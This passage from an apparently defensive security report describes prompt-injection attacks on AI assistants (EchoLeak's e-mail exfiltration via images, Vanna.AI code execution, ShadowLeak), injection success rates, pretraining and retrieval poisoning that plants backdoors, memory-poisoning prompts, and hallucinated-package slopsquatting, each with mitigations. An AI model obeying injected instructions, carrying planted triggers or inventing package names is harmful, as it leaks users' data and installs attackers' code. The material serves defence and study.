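| The browser fetches that address through an approved service | Improper output handling | Content security policy |

The attack relied on two separate failures, and fixing either one would have stopped it but left the other in place. If Copilot had displayed its answers as plain text, the browser would have had nothing to fetch, though the model would still have followed the instructions in the e-mail. The display would still have accepted outside images even if the model had ignored those instructions, so the next successful injection could have used them.

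Published classifications of EchoLeak differ. Reddy and Gujral put the retrieval step under excessive agency, because Copilot mixed an outsider's message into an answer about internal matters. This is defensible, since an assistant needs outside mail to summarise the inbox but rarely to describe an internal project. Ravia files the attack chain under OWASP numbers 1, 2 and 4 without naming the edition. In the 2025 list, those are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and poisoning, but in the 2023 list, number 2 is insecure output handling. Teams should record category names, because the numbers change meaning between editions.

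The official classification of EchoLeak has changed. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw as command injection in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft's record, as copied in the GCVE vulnerability database and updated in February 2026, now uses a broader CWE class for dangerous text in "output used by a downstream component". The broader class fits EchoLeak better because Copilot never ran a command for the attacker.

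### Output that a program runs

Improper output handling can be worse when the receiving program executes the text. Vanna.AI is a software library that lets people ask questions of a database in plain language. A model translates the question into a database query, and the library can show the result as a chart. The model writes a short Python program to draw the chart, and the library runs it.

In May 2024 the software company JFrog disclosed a flaw in this last step. JFrog's *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024) explains that a user could word a question so that the model wrote a different program instead of the chart code, and the library would run it, which is known as remote code execution (RCE). Charts were on by default, so any service that passed visitors' questions to the library in its standard configuration was exposed. The flaw, CVE-2024-5565, has a CVSS score of 8.1, and the GCVE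 (2024) entry classifies it as code injection. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* acknowledges that Tong Liu, a researcher on the Huntr bug bounty platform, found it independently.

The attacker again used prompt injection, this time directly in the question. The damage occurred because the application ran the model's text with its own access to files and networks. Vulners' *CVE-2024-5826 Remote Code Execution via Prompt Injection in vanna-ai/vanna*, which describes a closely related flaw in the same function, identifies the lack of a sandbox as the root cause. A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can reach only what its owner has allowed.

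Vanna.AI needs different remedies from Copilot. Escaping turns special characters into harmless text, which works for an answer shown on a screen but not for code that has to run. The fastest mitigation would have been to turn charts off by changing one setting. A sandbox without network access takes longer to set up but keeps the feature. In the safest design, the model only chooses a chart type and two columns from a fixed list, and code written by the developers draws the chart. Users then lose the unusual charts that only free-form code can produce.

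### Five controls in order of speed

The times below are estimates for a small team that controls its application's code. The last column lists what can still go wrong.

| Control | Time | Part of EchoLeak it breaks | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block automatic loading of outside content | Hours | The browser's request | Clicks on links; approved sites that relay requests; requests sent from a server |
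| Add an input filter | About a day, then tuning | The e-mail's entry, if the filter recognises it | New wording; blocked legitimate mail |
| Keep outside mail out of retrieval | A day or two if the store records who sent each message; otherwise weeks | The e-mail's entry | Outside text that a colleague has forwarded |
| Encode output for its destination | Days | The link or image in the answer | False statements; output that is meant to run |
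| Redesign so that untrusted text cannot trigger actions | Weeks or months | The effect of following the e-mail | Wrong values in permitted fields |

Reddy and Gujral made a similar comparison of eight defences against six parts of the attack. The comparison is based on reasoning, not experiments, although a sentence about it refers to "our tests". They expect four of the defences to stop the automatic leak. Three of these act where data leaves the system: a list of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, and a proxy that serves only approved media. The fourth is human approval.

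**Blocking outside content.** A content security policy is a line that the server sends along with the page. For an assistant that answers in text, it can be short:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self'; connect-src 'self'
```

A strict content security policy tells the browser to load the page's material, including images and background data, only from the application's own site. Copilot's policy failed because it allowed a long list of sites, and one permitted service would fetch content from any address. Before approving another site, the team has to check whether it forwards requests elsewhere, and it has to check its own site for the same problem.

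The policy controls what the browser loads automatically but does not stop a person from following a link. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon closed a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer rendering links. Removing links is less convenient for users, but it takes little work, and a team can restore links to its own sites later.

An input filter, such as the classifier Microsoft ran, is quick to install because the team can place a ready-made one in front of the model. But a malicious request may contain nothing unusual. The EchoLeak e-mail resembled a legitimate message, such as an auditor asking an employee for all the files on a project, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block some legitimate requests.

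*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapt to a filter get past most of the filters tested, though filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Filters that look for fixed phrases are weaker still, because a paraphrase can defeat them. Ravia recommends a filter that looks for outside text referring to private data. The idea is sensible, but Aim sold such guardrails, so a buyer should ask for results from independent testers who know how the product works.

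**Separating external e-mail from internal data.** One mitigation is to have the assistant search only internal sources unless the user asks for outside material. Reddy and Gujral propose trust tiers, with each answer drawing on a single tier. An employee could then have Copilot summarise a supplier's message, but the same answer could not draw on internal plans. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule, yet their comparison marks the rule as failing against the automatic leak. Both can be true if the comparison assumes that the e-mail has already reached the model. The rule keeps the e-mail from reaching the model, but does not stop data from leaving once it has.

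Excluding outside text limits some assistants more than others. The travel-expenses assistant from the opening example is partly meant to read hotels' invoices, so it would lose much of its purpose. The rule also relies on correct labels for where text came from. When a colleague forwards a supplier's message, the mail system may show the colleague as the sender even though the supplier wrote the text.

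Encoding output means rewriting it so that the receiving program treats all of it as content. On a web page, the `<` that opens an HTML tag becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as an ordinary character. A database needs a parameterised query and a command line needs its own form of quoting, so no single clean-up step works for every destination.

An assistant that displays formatted answers cannot encode everything, because headings and lists would disappear. Copilot's developers tried to detect dangerous links by their syntax and missed some variants. A more reliable method is to have the display software parse the answer, then delete every image and external link from the result. Parsing turns every way of writing an image into the same kind of object, so developers do not have to anticipate each variant. This takes longer than adding a policy line because the team has to find and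 test every place where answers appear, including e-mail notifications and phone apps.

**Redesigning the system.** The durable fix is to have one model read untrusted text and another take actions. In the example row for the expenses assistant, a first model without tools would read the invoice and return a date and an amount. Ordinary code would check that the date is a date and the amount is a number, then pass only those values to a second model, which can search the ledger. An instruction hidden in the invoice could still make the first model return a wrong amount, but the text of the instruction could not reach the second model.

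A general office assistant needs something more flexible, because people ask it about whole messages. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES as using information flow control to prevent indirect injection deterministically. In information flow control, every piece of data carries a label for its source and confidentiality, and anything derived from it inherits the label. Before the assistant acts, ordinary code checks the labels against a rule, which could, for instance, refuse any outside request that contains confidential data if an outsider's text influenced it. The decision depends on the labels, so rewording the e-mail does not help the attacker. But a wrong label defeats the rule, and a strict rule refuses some legitimate requests.

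Marking outside text with tags in the prompt takes less work. Reddy and Gujral call this a hard separation and instruct the model to treat anything between the tags as information only. The separation is weaker than the name suggests, because it still relies on the model following the developer's instruction over the attacker's.

### How often 2026 models follow injected text

If a filter misses an attack, the model may still ignore it, and newer models do so more often. The security firm Gray Swan provides a benchmark of indirect injections. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the following results, which Anthropic published with its model Claude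 Opus 5 in July 2026.

| Model | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. E-mail costs little to send, so an attacker can try many times. At that rate, 1,000 messages would produce about two successes if the assistant read them all. The comparison comes from the company whose models did best in it.

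OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol look much better. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports scores above 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks. Part of the gap may come from how attempts are counted. If 3% of independent attempts succeeded, an attacker would get through within fifteen attempts about 37% of the time. A score of 97% and a failure rate of 20% can therefore describe similar resistance. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes that figure for the newer model to OpenAI. If the report is right, nearly 3% of the indirect attacks in that test still worked.

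Attack success rates also vary by task. Opus 4.8 followed 0.5% of single attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark, but VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports a rate about sixty times higher when the same model operated a web browser. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested documents for compliance work, found average success rates of 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% for the older GPT-4o and between 84% and 90% for three small open models. Sonnet 5 followed only 2% of the instructions to leak data, so its average came mostly from other kinds of attack. A team that chooses a small open model to save money should expect its assistant to follow many injected instructions.

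Most of these tests use attacks prepared in advance, but people who can keep trying find more. In a public competition, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and that some methods worked across several model families. Switching to another supplier's model may therefore not remove a weakness.

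Extra safeguards around the model, such as input classifiers and action checks, help considerably in the developers' tests. They cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. For Opus 5, the rate fell from 3.7% to no successes in 129 scenarios, as The Space Lab reports. If those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, that result would still be compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of real situations. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that found an attack success rate of 0.00%, and a researcher's later targeted attack that worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials.

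Published attack success rates can help a team choose between models. To fill in the likelihood column, the team still has to test its own application, with its own documents and tools, and count how often an attacker succeeds in repeated attempts.

### Why closing the exit comes first

Willison identifies three conditions for this kind of theft: the system can read private data, it takes in text from an attacker, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The third can usually be removed with the least loss of usefulness, because hardly anyone needs an office assistant to load images from unknown websites, which is one way to send data out. An assistant without private data is of little use, and one that never reads outside text cannot help with most correspondence.

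A block on outside content is also more reliable than a filter. A filter has to judge the purpose of requests that can be worded in countless ways, so it may stop 200 test messages and still miss the next one. The browser only has to compare an address with a list. It makes the same decision however the e-mail is worded, and also when the model adds an outside image by mistake. The team can check the block in minutes by having the assistant display an image from a test server that is not on the list and then looking for a request in that server's log.

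However, the block only stops data from leaving by the route it covers. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, used a route that a browser policy does not control. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how a crafted e-mail led the research agent to search a Gmail inbox and then visit an attacker's address with what it had found. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request might never have appeared in the user's browser or in their company's monitoring of its own computers. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

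An assistant that fetches pages from a server therefore needs a second list of permitted addresses, on that server. Its tools also need limits, because a model that can send e-mail can leak data that way even if its answers appear as plain text.

Some attacks work without sending stolen data to the attacker or making the browser fetch anything. For example, an injected instruction can make the assistant give an employee the attacker's bank details as a supplier's new account. Only a check with the supplier through a known telephone number is likely to stop the employee from making the payment.

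## Poisoning with 250 planted documents

The EchoLeak e-mail could do harm only while its text was in Copilot's prompt. Poisoned material persists, so it can also affect answers to people who never received anything from the attacker.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest experiment on poisoned training data up to then, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of mostly public web text. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

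### 72 models and a gibberish test

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which produced 72 models.

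Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Gibberish is harmless, and researchers can detect it right after pretraining, whereas they can detect a backdoor that unlocks forbidden answers only after the model has learned to refuse them.

To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity expresses how hard a text of *n* tokens is to predict:

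```
perplexity = exp( -(1/n) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens) )
```

A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

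The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was about 0.00016%. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. The last column shows how many documents of the same length that would take.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
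|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

Attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed percentage of the training data, so larger models aren't protected by the extra clean text in their training sets. Collecting more of the web also helps attackers by giving them more places to plant the same 250 documents.

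Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text in their training data. The trigger's rarity probably matters too. If a phrase never occurs in clean documents, the model learns nothing from them about what should follow it.

General damage to a model depends instead on the share of the training text that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the text without targeting a particular behaviour, and performance on clean text worsened roughly as a power of the corrupted share. A developer who monitors only overall quality could therefore notice widespread corruption but miss a backdoor planted through 0.00016% of the data.

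### What the number leaves open

Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues skipped this stage for their 72 models. In a smaller test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then trained the model to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor. But the corrective examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor may have no such examples.

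Two 2026 papers examine these questions with models smaller than the largest in the original study. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs an outsider's program. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the backdoor survived the three stages of clean training that turned the models into agents. When poison made up 0.1% of the text and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

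Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short documents with the rare string, totaling about 500,000 tokens, close to the volume in the 250-document experiment. The agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single run, and a comparable run at the 0.1% rate reached 20%. A small amount of poison can thus cause an agent to take a harmful action occasionally after clean training, but 250 documents is not an established threshold for causing it reliably.

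In the other paper, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examine whether planted text would reach a training set. They simulated comments on public web pages and followed them through an openly published data pipeline. They found that 3.4% of pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and filtering kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages.

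This estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the original experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 pages with a planted comment contain far less poison than 250 of those documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survive.

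The two papers report opposite trends with model size. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor grew stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and later training removed more of it in larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, that training reduced a shift of 19 percentage points to 2.6. The planted behaviours may explain the difference, since ordinary chat training often involves comparisons but hardly ever includes a rare trigger. Nobody has yet tested either trend at the size of a leading commercial model.

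### The poisoning a team can affect

A team that rents its model cannot control the pretraining data, but it may control the fine-tuning data, the retrieval store and the assistant's memory, which can also be poisoned.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, and an attacker needs to poison only a few of them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In every case, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports over 90% success after poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%). A later round of clean training on preferred answers disabled that backdoor. A company that fine-tunes on customers' messages or contractors' work should assume one contributor could supply 90 examples.

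Poisoning a retrieval store takes fewer documents, because the attacker doesn't have to change the model. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reported 90% success when the attacker planted five texts per question in a store of millions of texts. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), that method works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the retrieved passages.

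*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) tested an attack that planted a single passage for each question. The store held 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and the system normally retrieved correct evidence for all 921 test questions. Each planted passage gave a wrong answer and dismissed other sources as outdated. A plain system, which passes the ten best matches to the model, then gave the attacker's answer to 81.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The figure was 24.4% for the most resistant design, in which the model wrote small programs to search and compare a larger body of text on the topic. All the systems used GPT-5-mini, so results may differ for other models.

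*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found that altering one passage after retrieval raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.4% to 35.7%, and altering three raised it to 72.0%. The attacker in Korn's test had advantages that a real attacker may lack, such as knowing the exact question. But employees ask an expenses assistant predictable questions, so someone who can edit its policy folder can guess ones like "What is the hotel limit?"

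An assistant's memory is the set of facts and preferences it carries from one conversation to the next. On 10 February, Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary businesses were trying to add entries about themselves to it. Their websites offered a button to summarise a page with AI, which opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten prompt. The prompt asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies among links in e-mail traffic.

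Those are counts of attempts. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time but gives no success rate. The method is hard to filter because the prompt reaches the assistant as if the employee had typed it, so a check on outside documents misses it.

### Controls in order of speed

The times are estimates for a small team that runs its own store.

| Control | Time | What it protects | What remains |
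|---|---|---|---|
| Clear memory | Minutes per user | An assistant that already holds a planted entry | The next planted entry; the user also loses useful ones |
| Restrict who can write to the store | Hours | The store, against new planting | Poison already inside; mistakes by approved writers |
| Quarantine new items and roll back bad ones | A day or two if the store keeps snapshots | The store, before and after an attack | Poison that reviewers miss or that is older than the snapshots |
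| Record the source of each item | Days for new items, weeks for old ones | The team's ability to find and remove related items | False text from a correctly recorded source |
| Filter training data | Weeks, plus retraining | A model that the team trains itself | Poison that reads like ordinary prose |
| Test for hidden behaviours | Weeks, with no clear end | The choice of model | Triggers that nobody thinks to try |

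Clearing memory is the fastest fix, but it repairs only one user's assistant and does not prevent another attack. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. Security teams can search e-mail and chat for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". Turning memory off is simpler where it adds little.

The fastest mitigation for the store is to restrict who can write to it, because Korn's attack requires write access. The team has to account for every way documents enter the store, including automatic ones. If a nightly job copies the company wiki into the store, everyone who can edit the wiki can also write to the store. To check the restriction, a tester can use an unapproved account to try to add a harmless document with a made-up fact, before and after the change, and ask the assistant about that fact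 each time.

The expenses assistant needs hotels' invoices, so it can keep them in a separate collection from the travel policy. Only two people in the finance department may change the policy, and the assistant never searches the invoices to answer questions about the rules. A hotel could still send a false invoice, but could not use it to change the hotel limit the assistant reports.

Quarantine keeps new items out of retrieval until somebody approves them. That suits a policy folder with a few changes a month, but would overwhelm a team that receives thousands of documents a day. Rollback returns the document store to an earlier snapshot, and the team then adds the legitimate changes again. It works only if the snapshot predates the attack, and it doesn't remove memories or saved summaries that the assistant made from the poisoned document.

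Source records make that clean-up possible. For each passage, the store keeps the original file, the person or program that added it, and the date. When one document turns out to be false, the team can find everything else from the same account. The records do not show whether a document is true, and adding them to an existing store is slow because someone has to trace where each file came from.

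None of these controls helps if the model was poisoned before the team obtained it. The poisoned behaviour is in the model's parameters, and its trigger can arrive in an employee's question or a file name, so the assistant would respond to it even if the store were empty. Tampered model files and malicious packages also come from upstream, but they fall under supply-chain compromise.

Testing the model is of limited help because a backdoor stays hidden until a tester happens to use the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and did not issue the planted command on a standard set of clean prompts. Souly and colleagues review methods that search the input for odd strings, try to reconstruct triggers, or compare a model's internal patterns with those of clean models. Searching for odd strings raises false alarms on normal text and would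 miss a trigger that looks like an ordinary file path.

Hu and colleagues recommend running the deployed agent in a sandbox with few permissions and checking risky commands before they execute. A team can do this without knowing the trigger. These measures would stop a planted download command, but not slanted advice about which supplier to choose.

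## Hallucinated software packages

A coding model can lead someone to install malicious code even if nobody has poisoned the model. This can happen when the model invents a package name and an attacker has already published malicious code under that name.

Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers install from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The command `pip install` or `npm install`, followed by a name, downloads the package and any other packages it needs. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) notes that anyone with an e-mail address can publish on either registry and that neither reviews first-time uploads.

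An attacker can ask a model ordinary programming questions, note which packages in its answers are missing from the registry, and publish malware under one of those names. A developer who later asks a similar question may get the same name and install the package. Installing a package can run its author's code, so the attacker may steal the developer's passwords before the developer uses the package. A coding agent with permission to run commands can suggest and install the package without a person reading its name.

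According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation introduced the term "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025. He adapted it from "typosquatting", in which an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a popular package's name.

### How often models invent names

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, published at USENIX Security in 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often 16 models hallucinate packages. They took half their questions from Stack Overflow and had a model write the other half from descriptions of popular packages. They generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples, collected package names from the install commands, and also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 440,445 (19.7%) were not in the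 package registries. These included 205,474 different names.

Open models invented 21.7% of the package names they gave, and commercial models invented 5.2%. All three commercial models were versions of OpenAI's GPT, so the study did not test other companies' commercial models. The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. The repeated names are the ones useful to an attacker, who can collect them without seeing anyone's conversations.

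Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions to five newer models, which could not look up package names, and collected 199,840 answers. A name counted as invented only if no package had that name when the model wrote it.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
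| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini does best in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. The figures come from the fourth version of a single-author preprint. Earlier versions reported a range of 4.62 to 6.10%, but they had counted some correct import statements as invented packages.

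Churilov concludes that these models are level with the best commercial ones of 2024. The comparison is inexact because Spracklen and colleagues got their package names mostly by asking the models for a list, while Churilov took them from install commands and import statements. Still, DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model and falls within the commercial range, so the earlier gap between open and commercial models has closed among large models.

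The gap has probably not closed for small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The average would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted Python's built-in modules as invented packages, so a team comparing published rates should check how each study defines an invented package.

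In the 2024 data, 81% of the invented package names came from only one model. Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented. An attacker who registered one of these could reach customers of four AI companies.

### Names that somebody registered

The security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models kept suggesting in place of the real huggingface_hub. Aikido, a security company, reports that the package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

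In January 2026, Aikido researcher Charlie Eriksen registered the package name react-codeshift before an attacker could. The name combines those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that the name had spread to 237 code repositories and that downloads continued after Eriksen claimed it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that the PhantomRaven campaign used 126 malicious npm packages, downloaded 86,434 times, to steal developers' access tokens. Koi Security, which discovered the campaign, said the attacker deliberately picked package names that models invent, according to The Hacker News (2025). Even if Koi is right, the download total does not show how many victims got a package name from a model.

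Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens. At least one of those packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others. At least 23 more suggested names had hosted malware that the registries had already removed.

These rates help estimate the likelihood column. If a team gets 10,000 coding answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 275 will contain an invented package name. If strangers have registered 1.1% of those names by the time someone tries to install them, about three answers will point to a stranger's package, which may well be harmless. The real number could be higher because attackers have reason to register the names that models repeat most. The likelihood per answer is low, but the impact is high because a single installation can expose a developer's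 credentials.

Agents can make the same mistake with code repositories. A GitHub address includes the owner's name, which people often leave out when they ask an assistant to copy a project. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models gave the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular repositories. In tests with one such project, coding assistants fetched a repository the researchers controlled in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts, depending on the assistant. The researchers chose a project that models tend to get wrong, so a typical request would fetch the wrong repository less often.

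### Why telling the model not to guess is not enough

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to how developers train and test models. In pretraining, a model can learn spelling from patterns across many examples. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a person's birthday can only produce a plausible date. The paper's analysis implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than "I don't know", so developers who tune models for such tests reward guessing. When the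 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Hallucination is avoidable on this account, since a model that never answered would make no errors. But an instruction in the prompt cannot supply a fact the model never learned, and the model may not detect that the fact is missing.

Package names can be arbitrary. Spracklen and colleagues tried restricting models to their most probable next tokens, and the rate of invented names rose slightly. Models often assign the highest probability to a false name, which is also why the same name recurs. Asking models to review their own suggestions helped one model a little and the other hardly at all.

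### A name that exists can still be wrong

The usual precaution of looking a package up in the registry before installing it mostly catches harmless cases, where nobody has registered the name and the installation would fail anyway. If an attacker has registered the name, the lookup succeeds.

In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four package names that a recent paper had cited as examples of hallucinations and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The tabula package on PyPI formats plain-text tables and was last updated in 2012. The developer would have wanted tabula-py. Nothing suggests that tabula is malicious, but the example shows that developers can check that a package exists and still install the wrong software.

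Lookups also produce false alarms. Python code that correctly uses `import cv2` needs a package called opencv-python, so a tool has to translate the import name into the package name before looking it up. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector that does this translation and adds a classifier based on ten features of each package's name and registry record. This works better than a lookup alone, but a classifier can miss a malicious package with an ordinary-looking record.

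### Controls between the answer and the installation

The estimated times assume a small team that manages its own computers.

| Control | Time | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each name against an approved list | Hours, starting from packages already in use | Every unapproved name, whether or not it exists | Bad approvals; people who bypass the check |
| Install only from an internal mirror | Days | The same names, even if someone forgets the check | Bad approvals; malicious updates that the team copies in |
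| Separate the model's proposal from the installation | Days for one agent | An agent installing whatever it names | Errors in claims that the check does not cover |
| Ground answers in a list of real packages | Days or weeks | Some invented names, half at best in the tests below | All the others |

**The approved list** is the fastest mitigation. Most projects already have a lock file, which records the exact packages the project uses, and a team can combine these files into a first list in an afternoon. A script then blocks any other package until a named colleague has approved it. That person should find the package through the project's official documentation, then check who publishes it and how long it has existed. Spracklen and colleagues call curated lists blunt and say they need constant upkeep. This is a fair objection for a public service with millions of users, but a team that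 adds a few packages a month can manage the upkeep.

The check has to run on the developer's own machine before installation, because malware may already have run there by the time a build server checks the package. To test the check, someone can try to install a harmless package that isn't on the list.

Some teams refuse any package younger than, say, a week, hoping the registry will remove malware by then. PhantomRaven shows the limits of this approach. Koi Security dates the second wave of uploads to September and October 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that at least 80 packages were still available on 29 October.

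**An internal mirror** is a company server that holds copies of approved packages. Once the team points its installation tools at the mirror and blocks the public registries, developers cannot skip the check. This protection fails if the mirror fetches missing packages automatically, as many teams allow for convenience, because it would then download the attacker's package on request. Neither a mirror nor a list protects a team that accepts a malicious update from an attacker who has taken over a genuine, already approved package.

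**Separating the claim from the action** matters most for agents. The agent writes its proposal in a fixed format and has no permission to install anything. Ordinary code makes the decision:

```
proposal = package name and version from the model
if proposal is on the approved list:
    install that version from the mirror
else:
    send the proposal to a reviewer
```

The model can be wrong as often as before, but a wrong name now costs a reviewer a few minutes.

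**Grounding** means having the model answer from a named source, often through retrieval. Spracklen and colleagues stored 65,000 statements about what popular Python packages are for and added the five closest matches to each prompt. They compared this with self-review and with fine-tuning on answers that contained only real packages.

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, invented names | CodeLlama 7B, invented names |
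|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Self-review | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Grounding | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

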